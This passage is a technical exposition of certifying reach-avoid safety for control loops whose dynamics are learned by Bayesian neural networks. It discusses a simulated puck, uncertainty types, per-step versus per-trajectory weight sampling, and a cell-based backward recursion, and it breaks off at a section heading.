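# Certifying closed-loop safety with Bayesian neural network models of the dynamics

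## The closed loop, the learned model and the probability to be bounded

A controller and the physical system it steers form a closed loop. The controller picks an action based on the system's current state, and that action changes the state on which the next action is based. Certifying the loop means proving that, with at least a stated probability, it behaves acceptably, which usually means that the system reaches a goal without touching anything forbidden. The proof needs a model of how the system moves. Engineers who cannot write down the equations of motion can fit a neural network to recorded movements, but the network will be wrong somewhere, most likely where the recordings were sparse. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, so its predictions come with a measure of how far off they may be. Here, a certificate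 is a proven lower bound on the loop's probability of success under the whole weight distribution.

### A puck among obstacles

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, steered a simulated puck across a plane to a goal, and Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, built the experiments of their extended study on the same puck. Four numbers describe its state: two coordinates of position and two of velocity. The controller pushes it with a force that has two components, each between −1 and 1. With the extended study's settings (a time step of 0.35, a mass of 5, a friction coefficient of 1), one step of the motion comes to

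$$\text{new position} = \text{position} + 0.35 \times \text{velocity}$$
$$\text{new velocity} = 0.93 \times \text{velocity} + 0.07 \times \text{push}$$

The puck keeps most of its velocity from one step to the next, so it cannot stop quickly. If it heads for an obstacle at speed 0.5 and the controller brakes as hard as it can, the two equations show that the puck takes six steps to stop and slides about 0.55 units. A controller that brakes only when the next state would be a collision therefore brakes too late, so checking one step ahead cannot establish safety.

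The extended study has three obstacle layouts. In v1, a single obstacle lies directly between the start and the goal. Layout v2 adds two more obstacles, which close off one side of the plane, and Zigzag has five interleaving triangles.

The model is fitted without the two equations, using only observed transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. For v1, Wicker and colleagues started from random state-action pairs and then ran 15 episodes of 20 trajectories, with at most 25 steps per trajectory, updating the model and the controller as the data came in. The episodes therefore supplied at most 7,500 transitions.

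### The model and its two kinds of uncertainty

The learned model of the loop is

$$x_k = f^w(x_{k-1}, u_{k-1}) + v_k, \qquad u_k = \pi_k(x_k).$$

Here $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $u_k$ the action, $\pi$ the controller and $f^w$ a neural network with weights $w$. The noise $v_k$ is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. For the puck, the network has six inputs (four for the state, two for the push), one hidden layer of 50 units and four outputs, so $w$ has 554 entries, including biases.

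Bayesian inference starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over weights chosen before any data come in, and updates it on the data set $\mathcal{D}$ by Bayes' rule:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) = \frac{p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior. Weight vectors that predict the recorded transitions well get a large share of it and the others get little. Averaging the network's predictions over the posterior yields the posterior predictive distribution, the distribution of the next state $\bar{x}$ given the current state $x$ and action $u$:

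$$p(\bar{x} \mid (x,u), \mathcal{D}) = \int \mathcal{N}\big(\bar{x} \mid f^w(x,u), \sigma^2 I\big)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

The covariance of this distribution splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}[\bar{x}] = \mathrm{Cov}_w\big[f^w(x,u)\big] + \sigma^2 I.$$

The term $\mathrm{Cov}_w[f^w(x,u)]$ measures how much predictions of where the puck goes next vary across plausible networks. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true dynamics, and more data can reduce it. The term $\sigma^2 I$ is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the system itself, which remains no matter how many transitions one records.

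*Learning and Policy Search in Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2016) makes the same distinction but with a more flexible noise model. Its network takes a random number as an input alongside the state and the action, to represent unmeasured influences such as gusts of wind on a boat. This noise can be stronger in some states than in others, or can split the next state into several separate outcomes. The model that Wicker and colleagues certify has only the additive noise term, with the same $\sigma$ in every state, so parts of the model not meant to represent any more complicated randomness in the real system have to absorb it.

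### What the inference methods return

Nobody can compute the posterior of a realistic network exactly, because the weights enter through nonlinear layers. In practice, one uses an approximate posterior whose form depends on the approximation method.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) runs a random walk through weight space whose long-run distribution is the true posterior, and returns a list of sampled weight vectors. Wicker and colleagues drew 500 samples for v1, so in practice their posterior is a collection of a few hundred networks.

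Variational inference (VI) approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians. The result is a formula, typically specified by a mean and a spread for each weight. VI scales better than HMC but tends to understate uncertainty, which affects the certified numbers.

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep dropout on at prediction time and pass the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance plus a constant noise term is the predictive variance. They also derive the dropout training objective as a variational approximation to a deep Gaussian process. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using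 Deep Ensembles*, question this interpretation. They argue that any sensible approximation to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and that when users fix the dropout rate without looking at the data, it seems more natural to regard dropout as an average over many networks that share weights.

A deep ensemble is constructed without a Bayesian derivation. It consists of several networks (five by default) trained separately on the same data from different random initial weights. Each network $m$ outputs a mean $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$, and the ensemble's prediction is the equally weighted mixture. Its variance is the average of the $\sigma_m^2$ plus the variance of the $\mu_m$ around their mean. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials*, which studies ensembles as dynamics models, uses the disagreement between the networks to represent epistemic uncertainty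 and each network's own variance to represent aleatoric uncertainty. One can treat five networks as a posterior that gives each of them probability 1/5, but no theorem connects that distribution to the posterior given by Bayes' rule.

### The probability in question

Let $G$ be the set of goal states and $S$ the set of permitted states outside the goal. Everything else is unsafe: the obstacles, for the puck, and whatever lies out of bounds. Over a horizon of $N$ steps from a starting state $x_0$, the safety probability is the chance of never leaving the permitted region:

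$$P_{\text{safe}}(x_0) = \Pr\big[x_k \in S \cup G \ \text{ for all } k \le N \mid x_0, \pi\big].$$

The reach-avoid probability is the chance of reaching the goal in time without first entering an unsafe state:

$$P_{\text{reach}}(x_0) = \Pr\big[\exists k \le N:\ x_k \in G \ \text{ and } \ x_j \in S \ \text{ for all } j < k \mid x_0, \pi\big].$$

Neither probability bounds the other. A puck that sits still in an empty corner is safe but never reaches the goal. A puck that passes through the goal at step 12 and hits a wall at step 15 still counts as a success for reach-avoid, since that definition places no condition on what happens after the goal. Both probabilities also depend only on the puck's states at whole time steps. At speed 0.5 the puck covers 0.175 units per step, so it could pass through an obstacle thinner than that between two consecutive states without the collision affecting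 either probability. The problem setup has to exclude such cases, for instance by adding a margin around the obstacles.

Wicker and colleagues certify reach-avoid. Computing it exactly is out of reach, and the trouble starts at the second step. (The formulas here follow their convention of drawing new weights at every step; one could also draw them once per run.)

Fix the starting state $x_0$. The distribution of $x_1$ is the posterior predictive distribution at $x_0$, an integral over 554 weights. If HMC has turned the posterior into 500 weight vectors, this integral collapses into an average of 500 Gaussians, which one can still write down. But now the network has to take $x_1$ as its input, and $x_1$ is no longer a point:

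$$p(x_2) = \int p\big(x_2 \mid (x_1, \pi_1(x_1)), \mathcal{D}\big)\, p(x_1)\, dx_1.$$

Passing a Gaussian through a layer of sigmoid units produces a distribution that is not Gaussian and in general has no closed form. This happens to each of the 500 components under each of the 500 networks, and the resulting density is the input for step three. With a Gaussian posterior from VI, even $p(x_1)$ has no closed form. Wicker and colleagues report run times for a horizon of 50 steps.

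### From better controllers to formal bounds

This difficulty predates BNN models of dynamics. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, give a full account of PILCO, a 2011 method for learning a controller from very few trials. Its model is a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution placed directly on functions, without a neural network. Their argument for using it also applies to BNNs. Many different transition functions fit a small data set, and long predictions tend to leave the range of the data. There, a single fitted function gives essentially arbitrary predictions with no measure of uncertainty, whereas a distribution over functions spreads out.

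PILCO also needs the distribution of the next state when the current state is uncertain, and this distribution is again intractable to compute exactly. Deisenroth and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian at every step, either by matching the mean and variance of the true distribution or by linearising the model. They warn that linearising can produce distributions that are too narrow.

In *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models* (2016), Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen replaced PILCO's Gaussian process with a dropout network. The Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of trials. They could not pass a state distribution through the network analytically, so they passed sampled states (particles) through it instead. After each step they fitted a Gaussian to the particles and drew new ones from it. PILCO makes the same simplification, and it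 proved crucial for learning. On a benchmark where a cart must swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it, their method matched PILCO's loss within 26 trials and ended with a loss about 25 per cent lower.

Depeweg and colleagues studied systems where exploration could damage the equipment, so all learning had to come from an existing batch of data. They simulated whole runs with sampled network weights and tuned the controller to minimize the average cost. To their knowledge, this gave the first model-based solution of Wet-Chicken, a 20-year-old benchmark with a paddler near a waterfall. The method also gave promising results on gas turbine control.

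All of this work estimates an expected cost and then lowers it. A Gaussian refit introduces an error of unknown size and sign. That error is tolerable when the aim is a better controller, which one can test afterwards, but not when the aim is a guarantee that the puck arrives safely nine times out of ten.

In 2021 Wicker and colleagues proposed a method for computing formal bounds for repeated BNN predictions, which they described as an open problem to the best of their knowledge. The method works backwards from the goal without computing the distribution of $x_k$, and at each step it keeps only a lower bound on the true probability. The extended study added new algorithms for finding controllers that give a high lower bound, and experiments on how the choice of inference method and network affects the bound.

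### What a certificate claims, and where it can fail

For the puck, a certificate is a statement that, from every starting state in this small region, with this controller and this posterior, the probability of reaching the goal within $N$ steps without a collision is at least $K$. Everything in that statement is fixed. Wicker and colleagues state that their bounds hold only for one trained BNN. If someone refits the network on new data, or on the old data with a different inference method, the old $K$ no longer applies and a new bound must be computed.

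Let $P_{\text{approx}}$ be the reach-avoid probability under the approximate posterior, $P_{\text{exact}}$ the same probability under the exact posterior, and $P_{\text{world}}$ the actual puck's success rate. The theorem establishes $K \le P_{\text{approx}}$, but a guarantee for the actual puck would require $K \le P_{\text{world}}$.

The computed value of $K$ can be too low, which doesn't overstate safety but may lead someone to reject a good controller. In an obstacle-free version of the puck task, Wicker and colleagues certified an average lower bound of 0.44 for a controller that succeeded in about 74 per cent of simulated runs. When they added an obstacle, the region directly behind it got a bound of zero, although simulated runs from there reached the goal safely. An error is harmful if it makes $K$ exceed $P_{\text{approx}}$. This can happen through a programming mistake, for example,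 or because someone estimated by sampling a quantity that the proof needs exactly. This step can at least be inspected, since $K$ and $P_{\text{approx}}$ are both mathematical objects.

When inference is approximate, the proof no longer determines whether $P_{\text{approx}}$ lies above or below $P_{\text{exact}}$. In their appendix on limitations, Wicker and colleagues concede that if the posterior beliefs are flawed, for instance because the inference was too approximate, the certified probabilities may not match the true ones. The dangerous case is an approximate posterior that is too narrow, because it makes the simulated puck more predictable than the data justify, and predictable dynamics are easier to certify.

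Even exact inference does not guarantee that the model fits the real system, because a posterior can only distribute belief among the functions that the architecture can express, under the noise that the model assumes. As Lakshminarayanan and colleagues point out, Bayesian averaging presupposes that the true model is among the candidates, and even exact averaging is not guaranteed to be robust once the inputs drift away from the training data. If the real table has a sticky patch that no recorded trajectory crossed, the model's predictions of the puck's motion there come from the prior and from extrapolation, and $K$ will be computed from them as precisely as anywhere else. The proof cannot expose this error, so one has to use outside evidence to check whether the model is calibrated, meaning that events to which it gives a probability of 0.9 happen about nine times in ten.

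## Drawing the weights once per trajectory or anew at every step

The posterior predictive distribution covers a single step, so extending it to a whole run requires deciding how long to keep each sampled weight vector. Per-trajectory sampling draws one weight vector and keeps it for the whole run, while per-step sampling draws a new one from the same posterior at every time step. The two schemes can give very different probabilities of success even with the same network, posterior and controller. The bounds of Wicker and colleagues apply to per-step sampling, but most physical machines have one set of dynamics that doesn't change from step to step.

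### Two probabilities from one posterior

Let $R(x_0,\dots,x_N)$ equal 1 if a sequence of states meets the reach-avoid condition, and 0 otherwise. Let $g_k^w$ be the density of the next state under one particular network,

$$g_k^w = \mathcal{N}\big(x_k \mid f^w(x_{k-1}, \pi_{k-1}(x_{k-1})),\, \sigma^2 I\big).$$

Per-trajectory sampling gives

$$P_{\text{traj}}(x_0) = \int \Big[ \int R(x_0,\dots,x_N) \prod_{k=1}^{N} g_k^w \; dx_1 \cdots dx_N \Big]\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

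The bracket is the reach-avoid probability of an ordinary, fully known network $w$, with only the noise left random. The outer integral averages that probability over the posterior. Per-step sampling gives

$$P_{\text{step}}(x_0) = \int R(x_0,\dots,x_N) \prod_{k=1}^{N} \Big[ \int g_k^w \; p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw \Big]\, dx_1 \cdots dx_N.$$

Here the bracket is the posterior predictive distribution, and the process evolves as if that distribution were the true law of motion. The two formulas differ only in whether the average over weights is taken outside or inside the product. They agree for $N=1$ but generally differ for $N \geq 2$, because averaging a product over the weights generally gives a different result from averaging each factor separately and then multiplying.

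### Why the certificates redraw the weights

Wicker and colleagues state in a remark in their extended study that they average over the posterior at each time step, so the weights do not stay fixed during a trajectory. They describe this as common in the literature and don't argue for it, but their method depends on it.

If one redraws the weights at every step, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. The process is then Markov, and one can compute the probability of success backwards from the goal as a function of the state alone. If one draws the weights once per trajectory, earlier states also help predict the next one. Suppose the puck has been losing speed faster than expected for five steps. That makes the high-friction networks more plausible for step six, but one can't tell it from the puck's current position and velocity. Only the pair (state, weights)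 is Markov in this case. For the puck, that pair has 4 + 554 = 558 entries, and a space of that size is too large to partition into cells.

One could instead run the backward computation separately for each weight vector, treating it as the true network, and average the results. With the 500 samples that HMC returned for the v1 layout, this would take 500 computations instead of one, which is compute-intensive but conceivable. A Gaussian posterior from VI covers infinitely many weight vectors, so one would have to group them somehow.

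The choice also affects which controllers are worth considering. Wicker and colleagues note that when the weights are drawn anew at every step, it is enough to consider deterministic controllers that depend only on the current state and the time. When the weights are drawn once per trajectory, a controller with memory can do better because it can use the first few steps to estimate how slippery the table is.

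### Neither probability bounds the other

Take a state that is a single number, starting at 0, with no noise and the dynamics

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + w.$$

The posterior for $w$ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Every state from 1 upwards is unsafe, and the run lasts 25 steps.

If $w$ stays fixed, the state after $k$ steps is $kw$, so the run fails exactly when $25w \ge 1$, or $w \ge 0.04$. This has probability $1 - \Phi(0.4) = 0.345$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. If $w$ is drawn anew at every step, positive and negative draws largely cancel, and the state at step 25 has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{25} = 0.5$. A symmetric random walk is at most twice as likely to cross a line by a given step as to be beyond it at that step, so the risk is at most $2(1-\Phi(2)) = 0.046$. A correct proof could therefore certify a safety probability of 0.95 under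 per-step sampling, even though the same posterior gives a probability of more than a third that the machine's true $w$ will carry it into the unsafe set.

The error can also go the other way. Suppose 1 per cent of the posterior is on weights that send the state into the unsafe set in one step, wherever it is, and the rest is on harmless weights. With fixed weights the risk is 0.01, however long the run lasts. If the weights are redrawn, each step has a 1 per cent chance of drawing the harmful ones, so the risk over 50 steps grows to $1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$.

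Jensen's inequality explains the result of the second example. Let $q(w)$ be the probability that a single step under weights $w$ stays safe, and suppose it is the same in every safe state. The probability of staying safe for $N$ steps is then the average of $q(w)^N$ if the weights are drawn once, and the $N$th power of the average of $q(w)$ if they are redrawn at every step. The inequality implies that the first is at least as large as the second, so redrawing is the cautious choice whenever the danger of a step doesn't depend on where the earlier steps have led. In the first example, the danger depends entirely on where they have led, because each error is harmless alone and the damage comes from many errors in the same direction.

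Real loops contain some of both, and feedback changes the mixture. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, studied a state that shrinks a little at every step while an unknown offset pushes it:

$$x_{k+1} = 0.95\,x_k + \theta + v_k.$$

They simulated 20,000 trajectories with $\theta$ held constant and with $\theta$ redrawn at every step, then did the same for a system whose multiplier is uncertain instead of its offset. In both systems, the trajectories spread much less when the uncertain parameter was redrawn. They conclude that prediction methods that treat successive evaluations of the model as independent can seriously understate uncertainty, which could lead to failures in safety-critical uses.

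In their offset example, a constant offset contributes a long-run variance of $s^2/(1-a)^2$ to the state and a redrawn one contributes $s^2/(1-a^2)$, where $a$ is the factor 0.95 and $s^2$ is the variance of $\theta$. The ratio is $(1+a)/(1-a)$, which is 39 for $a = 0.95$. If a controller halves the deviation at every step, so that $a = 0.5$, the ratio falls to 3. The gap between the two schemes is therefore widest for a system that corrects itself slowly, and a controller that steers strongly towards its reference path removes much of it. The puck's velocity, with its factor of 0.93, corrects itself fairly slowly without a controller.

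The difference between the schemes also depends on how smooth the learned function is. Hewing and colleagues point out that a Gaussian process approaches their redrawn offset when its functions vary so quickly that the values at neighbouring states are almost unrelated. A trajectory then has an almost unrelated error at each new state, even though the function never changes. The schemes can differ greatly only if errors persist across the region the system travels through, as one would expect with a small network with smooth activation functions.

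### A box of weights over many steps

The difference becomes concrete when a proof works with sets of weights. Let $B$ be a weight box with posterior probability $p$, and ignore the noise. Suppose a proof shows that the system succeeds over all $N$ steps as long as the weights used at each step lie in $B$.

Under per-trajectory sampling, the single draw lands in $B$ with probability $p$, so the success probability is at least $p$. Under per-step sampling, all $N$ draws have to land in $B$, and the same proof gives a lower bound of only $p^N$. For $p = 0.95$ and $N = 20$, the two bounds are 0.95 and 0.36. At 50 steps, the per-step bound falls to 0.08. A per-step bound of 0.95 over 20 steps would require the box $B$ to have a posterior mass of 0.9974. If noise is present and success has probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever the weights lie in $B$, both bounds are multiplied by $1-\delta$.

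Both bounds assume that the weights in use lie in $B$, but $p$ only requires the system to succeed with each $w$ in $B$ held constant, while $p^N$ has the stronger requirement that it succeed for every *sequence* of weight vectors from $B$. A proof that passes a range of states from one step to the next usually meets the stronger requirement anyway, because it doesn't track which weights produced which state. The probability of success may be higher than $p^N$, since draws outside the box may do no harm, and a backward computation may improve the bound by using a different box in each cell and at each step.

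*Bayesian forward invariance* shows what the fixed-weight reading can buy. The term comes from Leung and Paré (2025), in *Bayesian Safety Guarantees for Port-Hamiltonian Systems with Learned Energy Functions*. A port-Hamiltonian system is a physical model built from a stored energy and the known ways in which that energy flows and dissipates. Leung and Paré learn the energy function from data with a Gaussian process. Let $\theta$ index the candidate models and let $x^\theta(t)$ be the closed-loop trajectory under model $\theta$. They call a set $C$ of states $(1-\eta)$-Bayesian forward invariant if, for every starting state in $C$,

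$$\Pr\big[\,x^\theta(t) \in C \ \text{ for all } t \ge 0 \mid \mathcal{D}\,\big] \ge 1 - \eta.$$

The probability is over $\theta$ alone, and $\theta$ keeps its value for the whole trajectory. Their proof first picks a set of models with posterior mass at least $1-\eta$. The controller must then satisfy a barrier condition at every state and for every model in the set, which ensures that the motion at the edge of $C$ never points outwards. Each of these models therefore keeps the system in $C$ forever, and the safety probability is at least the mass of the set. (In their application there are two such sets, one for the energy and one for the direction of motion. With 5 per cent allowed for each, the final guarantee is 90 per cent.)

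This bound has no exponent, although the horizon is infinite. Under per-step sampling, the corresponding bound $p^N$ would tend to zero as $N$ grows. The infinite-horizon result relies on the equations of Leung and Paré having no random disturbance. With the Gaussian noise of the puck model, a shock large enough to violate safety will eventually occur whatever the weights are.

### What the simulation methods do

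Most researchers who simulate with BNN dynamics have kept the weights fixed throughout each trajectory. Gal and colleagues sample one weight vector per particle before the time loop starts and use it at every step. With dropout, they choose which units to switch off at the start and leave them off for the whole run. They criticise PILCO for ignoring the correlation between model errors at successive steps and therefore understating the uncertainty of later states.

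Their Gaussian refit after every step undoes some of this, because it makes a particle's new position independent of the weights the particle carries. In the example $x_{k+1} = x_k + w$, the variance then grows by 0.01 per step, so with many particles the standard deviation after 25 steps is 0.5, the same as if the weights were redrawn at every step. With fixed weights and no refit, it would be 2.5.

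Depeweg and colleagues also draw the weights before the time loop and redraw only the random input and the additive noise within a roll-out. But the first line of their formula for the expected cost averages over the weights separately at each time step. The next line, which they set equal to it, averages over the weights once for the whole run. These per-step and per-trajectory quantities are not equal in general. Wicker and colleagues cite a 2017 work by Depeweg and co-authors when they call redrawing the weights at every step common. In the policy-search paper, at least, the first line of the formula supports that reading, while the algorithm supports drawing the weights once per trajectory.

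Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, named the two options TS1 and TS∞ (TS for trajectory sampling). They send 20 particles through an ensemble of five networks. TS1 assigns each particle one of the five networks at random at every step, while TS∞ keeps each particle on the same network for the whole trial. They motivate TS∞ by the assumption that the true dynamics do not change over time. TS∞ also allows them to separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any later step. The average variance among particles with the same network is aleatoric, and the variance between the networks' average states is epistemic. TS1 does not allow this separation because every particle has passed through several networks.

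In their experiments on four simulated control tasks, the choice of model clearly affected performance, while more advanced ways of propagating uncertainty improved it only slightly. This finding isn't good evidence about certificates. The controller in those experiments chooses actions by expected reward and plans again from the observed state after every step, so it replaces an inaccurate forecast almost immediately. A certificate relies on a single forecast for the whole run and concerns rare bad outcomes, for which the two examples above showed differences by factors of 7 and 40.

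A Gaussian process has no weight vector to draw once and reuse, so keeping the function fixed along a trajectory takes some work. Hewing and colleagues describe an exact method that draws the first state from the model's prediction, adds this simulated transition to the data as if it were an observation, draws the second state from the updated model, and so on. Each trajectory is then consistent with a single function, but the computing time grows with the cube of the horizon. They also approximate the Gaussian process by a weighted sum of fixed basis functions and draw the coefficients once per trajectory, which makes the computing time linear in the horizon. In their small examples, ten basis functions gave results almost indistinguishable from the exact method, but realistic problems typically need hundreds to a few thousand.

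Every weight vector of a BNN defines a function, so a single draw can supply the dynamics for a whole trajectory. Simulating with fixed weights is as easy as with weights redrawn at every step, and the only difficulty is in proving bounds.

### When redrawing seems to give too much spread

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, appear to contradict the results above. They formulate trajectory sampling with new parameters at every step, as in TS1, and find that it overstates the spread of the trajectories, increasingly as errors accumulate. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) repeats the finding, whereas Hewing and colleagues had found that redrawing the parameters understates the spread.

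Both are right, because they compare with different things. Add noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the drift example, so that $x_{k+1} = x_k + w + v_k$, and let $s^2$ be the posterior variance of $w$. With $\sigma = s = 0.1$ the spread is:

| Trajectories | Variance after $k$ steps | Standard deviation after 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of the one real system | $k\sigma^2$ | 0.50 |
| Model, weights redrawn at every step | $k(\sigma^2 + s^2)$ | 0.71 |
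| Model, weights fixed per trajectory | $k\sigma^2 + k^2 s^2$ | 2.55 |

Frauenknecht and colleagues compare trajectories simulated with weights redrawn at every step to those of the real system, whose dynamics are fixed and whose runs differ only through noise. Hewing and colleagues compare them to the range of trajectories that someone who doesn't know the dynamics should expect. The spread of the simulated trajectories falls between the two.

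Frauenknecht and colleagues want simulated data that look like real data, to train a controller on, and for that purpose epistemic spread is contamination. Their method, Infoprop, removes it. In one dimension it works like this. At each step the networks supply an average prediction $\bar\mu$, a noise variance $\sigma^2$ and a variance $s^2$ that measures their disagreement. The method draws a next state $\hat{s}$ from the full model, with variance $\sigma^2 + s^2$, and treats it as a corrupted reading of what the real system would have done. The simulation continues from a normal distribution with

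$$\text{mean } \ \bar\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\,(\hat{s} - \bar\mu), \qquad \text{variance } \ \frac{\sigma^2 s^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}.$$

Averaged over the possible values of $\hat{s}$, the next state has variance $\sigma^2$, the same as in the estimated real system. The entropy of the normal distribution above measures how much information the model's errors have obscured at this step. Infoprop adds up these entropies along the run and stops the simulation when a single step or the running total exceeds a threshold. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, this allowed runs of up to 100 steps that stayed close to the real distribution, compared with 10 or 11 steps for two earlier methods.

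The derivation assumes that the model has negligible bias wherever the method uses it and, in effect, that the average prediction $\bar\mu$ is right, which is what is in doubt when certifying safety. In the drift example, the average network has $w = 0$, so a success rate computed from such runs would describe a system without drift and would not account for the chance that the real system drifts. The stopping rule gives some warning, but a stopped run is neither a success nor a failure.

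Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, turn the warning into a constraint. They use Infoprop simulations to train a safety filter, which replaces a proposed action with the nearest one it classifies as safe. The filter must keep the system out of failure states and out of regions where the entropy caused by model error exceeds a threshold. On a cart-pole task and a simulated walking robot, their method had at least two orders of magnitude fewer failures during training than established safe-learning methods. The method uses uncertainty about the weights to define regions to avoid, no longer as a factor in a probability, so Eisele and colleagues claim that safety carries over to the real system only insofar as the model approximates it well inside the permitted region.

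### Which reading fits which plant

If the plant (the physical system under control) is fixed but unknown, the right interpretation is to draw the weights $w$ once per trajectory. Computing the posterior by Bayes' rule already assumes that the same $w$ produced all the recorded transitions. Redrawing $w$ at every step during prediction drops that assumption.

$P_{\text{traj}}$ is then a degree of belief about one machine and need not equal a frequency over repeated runs. In the noise-free drift example, the machine fails either in every run or in none, depending on whether its $w$ is above 0.04. The value 0.345 is the probability that the machine is one that always fails. Across many machines, each with its own data and posterior, such probabilities should match the share that fail if the posteriors are calibrated.

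Per-step sampling suits a plant that changes over time only if the dynamics at each step are independent of those at the step before and vary exactly as widely as the posterior. More data would narrow the posterior, but if gusts of wind cause the variation, they would stay as strong as before. Variation from step to step belongs in the noise term, or in a random input like the one that Depeweg and colleagues redraw at every step while keeping the weights fixed.

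Most real drift is slow. As a battery runs down or a bearing wears, the error at each step is nearly the same as at the step before. Over a short horizon, such a plant behaves much more like one with fixed dynamics, with errors that add up. Over a long horizon, neither scheme describes it. A proof that covers every sequence of weights from a box is useful here because it also covers a plant whose dynamics drift, as long as they stay inside the box. If one believes with probability $p$ that they do, the bound is $p$, without the exponent. The barrier condition of Leung and Paré has the same property, since it holds at every state for every model in their set.

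The quantity $P_{\text{approx}}$, which the theorem of Wicker and colleagues bounds from below, is therefore $P_{\text{step}}$ under the approximate posterior. Applying $K$ to a puck with a fixed mass and friction coefficient also requires getting from $P_{\text{step}}$ to $P_{\text{traj}}$, and better inference doesn't help with that. Even with the exact posterior, $K$ can be well above the success probability for a fixed plant if the model's errors add up along the trajectory.

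## Computing the probability backwards over a partitioned state space

Per-step sampling makes it possible to compute the reach-avoid probability from the last step back to the first. Wicker and colleagues start from an exact recursion, which cannot be evaluated for a BNN. They replace it with a coarser recursion over finitely many cells, which gives a lower bound on the exact probability.

### The exact recursion

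Let $V_k(x)$ be the probability that the puck, in state $x$ at step $k$, reaches the goal by step $N$ without first entering an unsafe state. At step $N$ it has no moves left, so

$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ lies in the goal and 0 otherwise. For every earlier step,

$$V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x) \int V_{k+1}(\bar{x})\, p\big(\bar{x} \mid (x, \pi_k(x)), \mathcal{D}\big)\, d\bar{x}.$$

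A goal state has the value 1 at every step, because the reach-avoid condition does not depend on what happens after the puck reaches the goal. An unsafe state has the value 0. For a permitted state outside the goal, the value is the average of $V_{k+1}$ over the states the puck may reach in one move, weighted by the posterior predictive distribution.

We prove that $V_0(x_0)$ equals $P_{\text{reach}}(x_0)$ by induction backwards from step $N$, where $V_N$ is obviously correct. Suppose $V_{k+1}$ is correct for every state, and take a run that is in a permitted state $x$ outside the goal at step $k$. The run has neither failed nor reached the goal, so it succeeds exactly if the rest of it, from $x_{k+1}$ on, succeeds. Because the process is Markov, the probability of this given $x_{k+1} = \bar{x}$ is $V_{k+1}(\bar{x})$, whatever $x$ was. Averaging over $\bar{x}$ gives the formula. Wicker and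 colleagues write the same argument as a sum over the step at which the puck first enters the goal. They can add the terms because a run enters the goal for the first time only once.

The recursion needs only one function of the state per step, and a single backward pass covers all starting states, whereas a batch of simulated runs covers only the states it starts from. Two obstacles remain. A computer cannot store $V_k$ point by point because it is defined on a continuum of states, and the integral still contains the posterior over all 554 weights.

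### One number per cell

Because the state space is continuous, Wicker and colleagues partition $S \cup G$ into cells and keep one number $K_k(q)$ for each cell $q$ and step $k$, which has to be a lower bound on $V_k(x)$ for every state $x$ in the cell. In the extended study, the puck's cells are 0.02 wide in each position coordinate and 0.08 wide in each velocity coordinate. A cell that lies entirely in the goal gets $K_k(q) = 1$ at every step, and states outside $S \cup G$ count as 0. Box-shaped cells cannot match the slanted sides of the Zigzag triangles, so the bound is valid only if any cell that touches a triangle counts as unsafe.

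For the remaining cells, fix one weight vector $w$ and ask where it can send the puck from $q$. There are two reasons why the answer is a region and not a point. The puck may be anywhere in the cell, and noise displaces it. Gaussian noise has no limits, so Wicker and colleagues cut it off at a band. They choose a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1 and set

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{2\sigma^2}\;\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(\eta),$$

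so that the noise in any one coordinate lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ with probability $\eta$. They use $\eta = 0.99$ in the experiments, which puts the edge of the band at about $2.58\sigma$. The coordinates are independent, so all $n$ of them stay within the band with probability $\eta^n$. The landing region of $w$ is the set of all points

$$f^w(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma, \qquad x \in q, \quad \gamma \in [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^n.$$

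This region generally overlaps several cells, and each of them already has a value $K_{k+1}$ from the previous round of the computation. Wicker and colleagues sort the weight vectors by these values. They divide the range of probabilities into bins with edges $0 = v_0 \le v_1 \le \dots \le v_{n_p} = 1$, and let $H_i$ be the set of weight vectors for which $K_{k+1}$ lies between $v_{i-1}$ and $v_i$ everywhere in the landing region. Each $H_i$ then contributes its posterior mass multiplied by the lower edge of its bin:

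$$K_k(q) = \eta^n \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1} \int_{H_i} p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

The integral is the posterior probability of the network weights that move every state in the cell to states whose computed safety probability is at least a given value. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to compute a lower bound on such a probability for a single prediction, and the recursion applies it once for every cell and time step.

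### Three cells on a line

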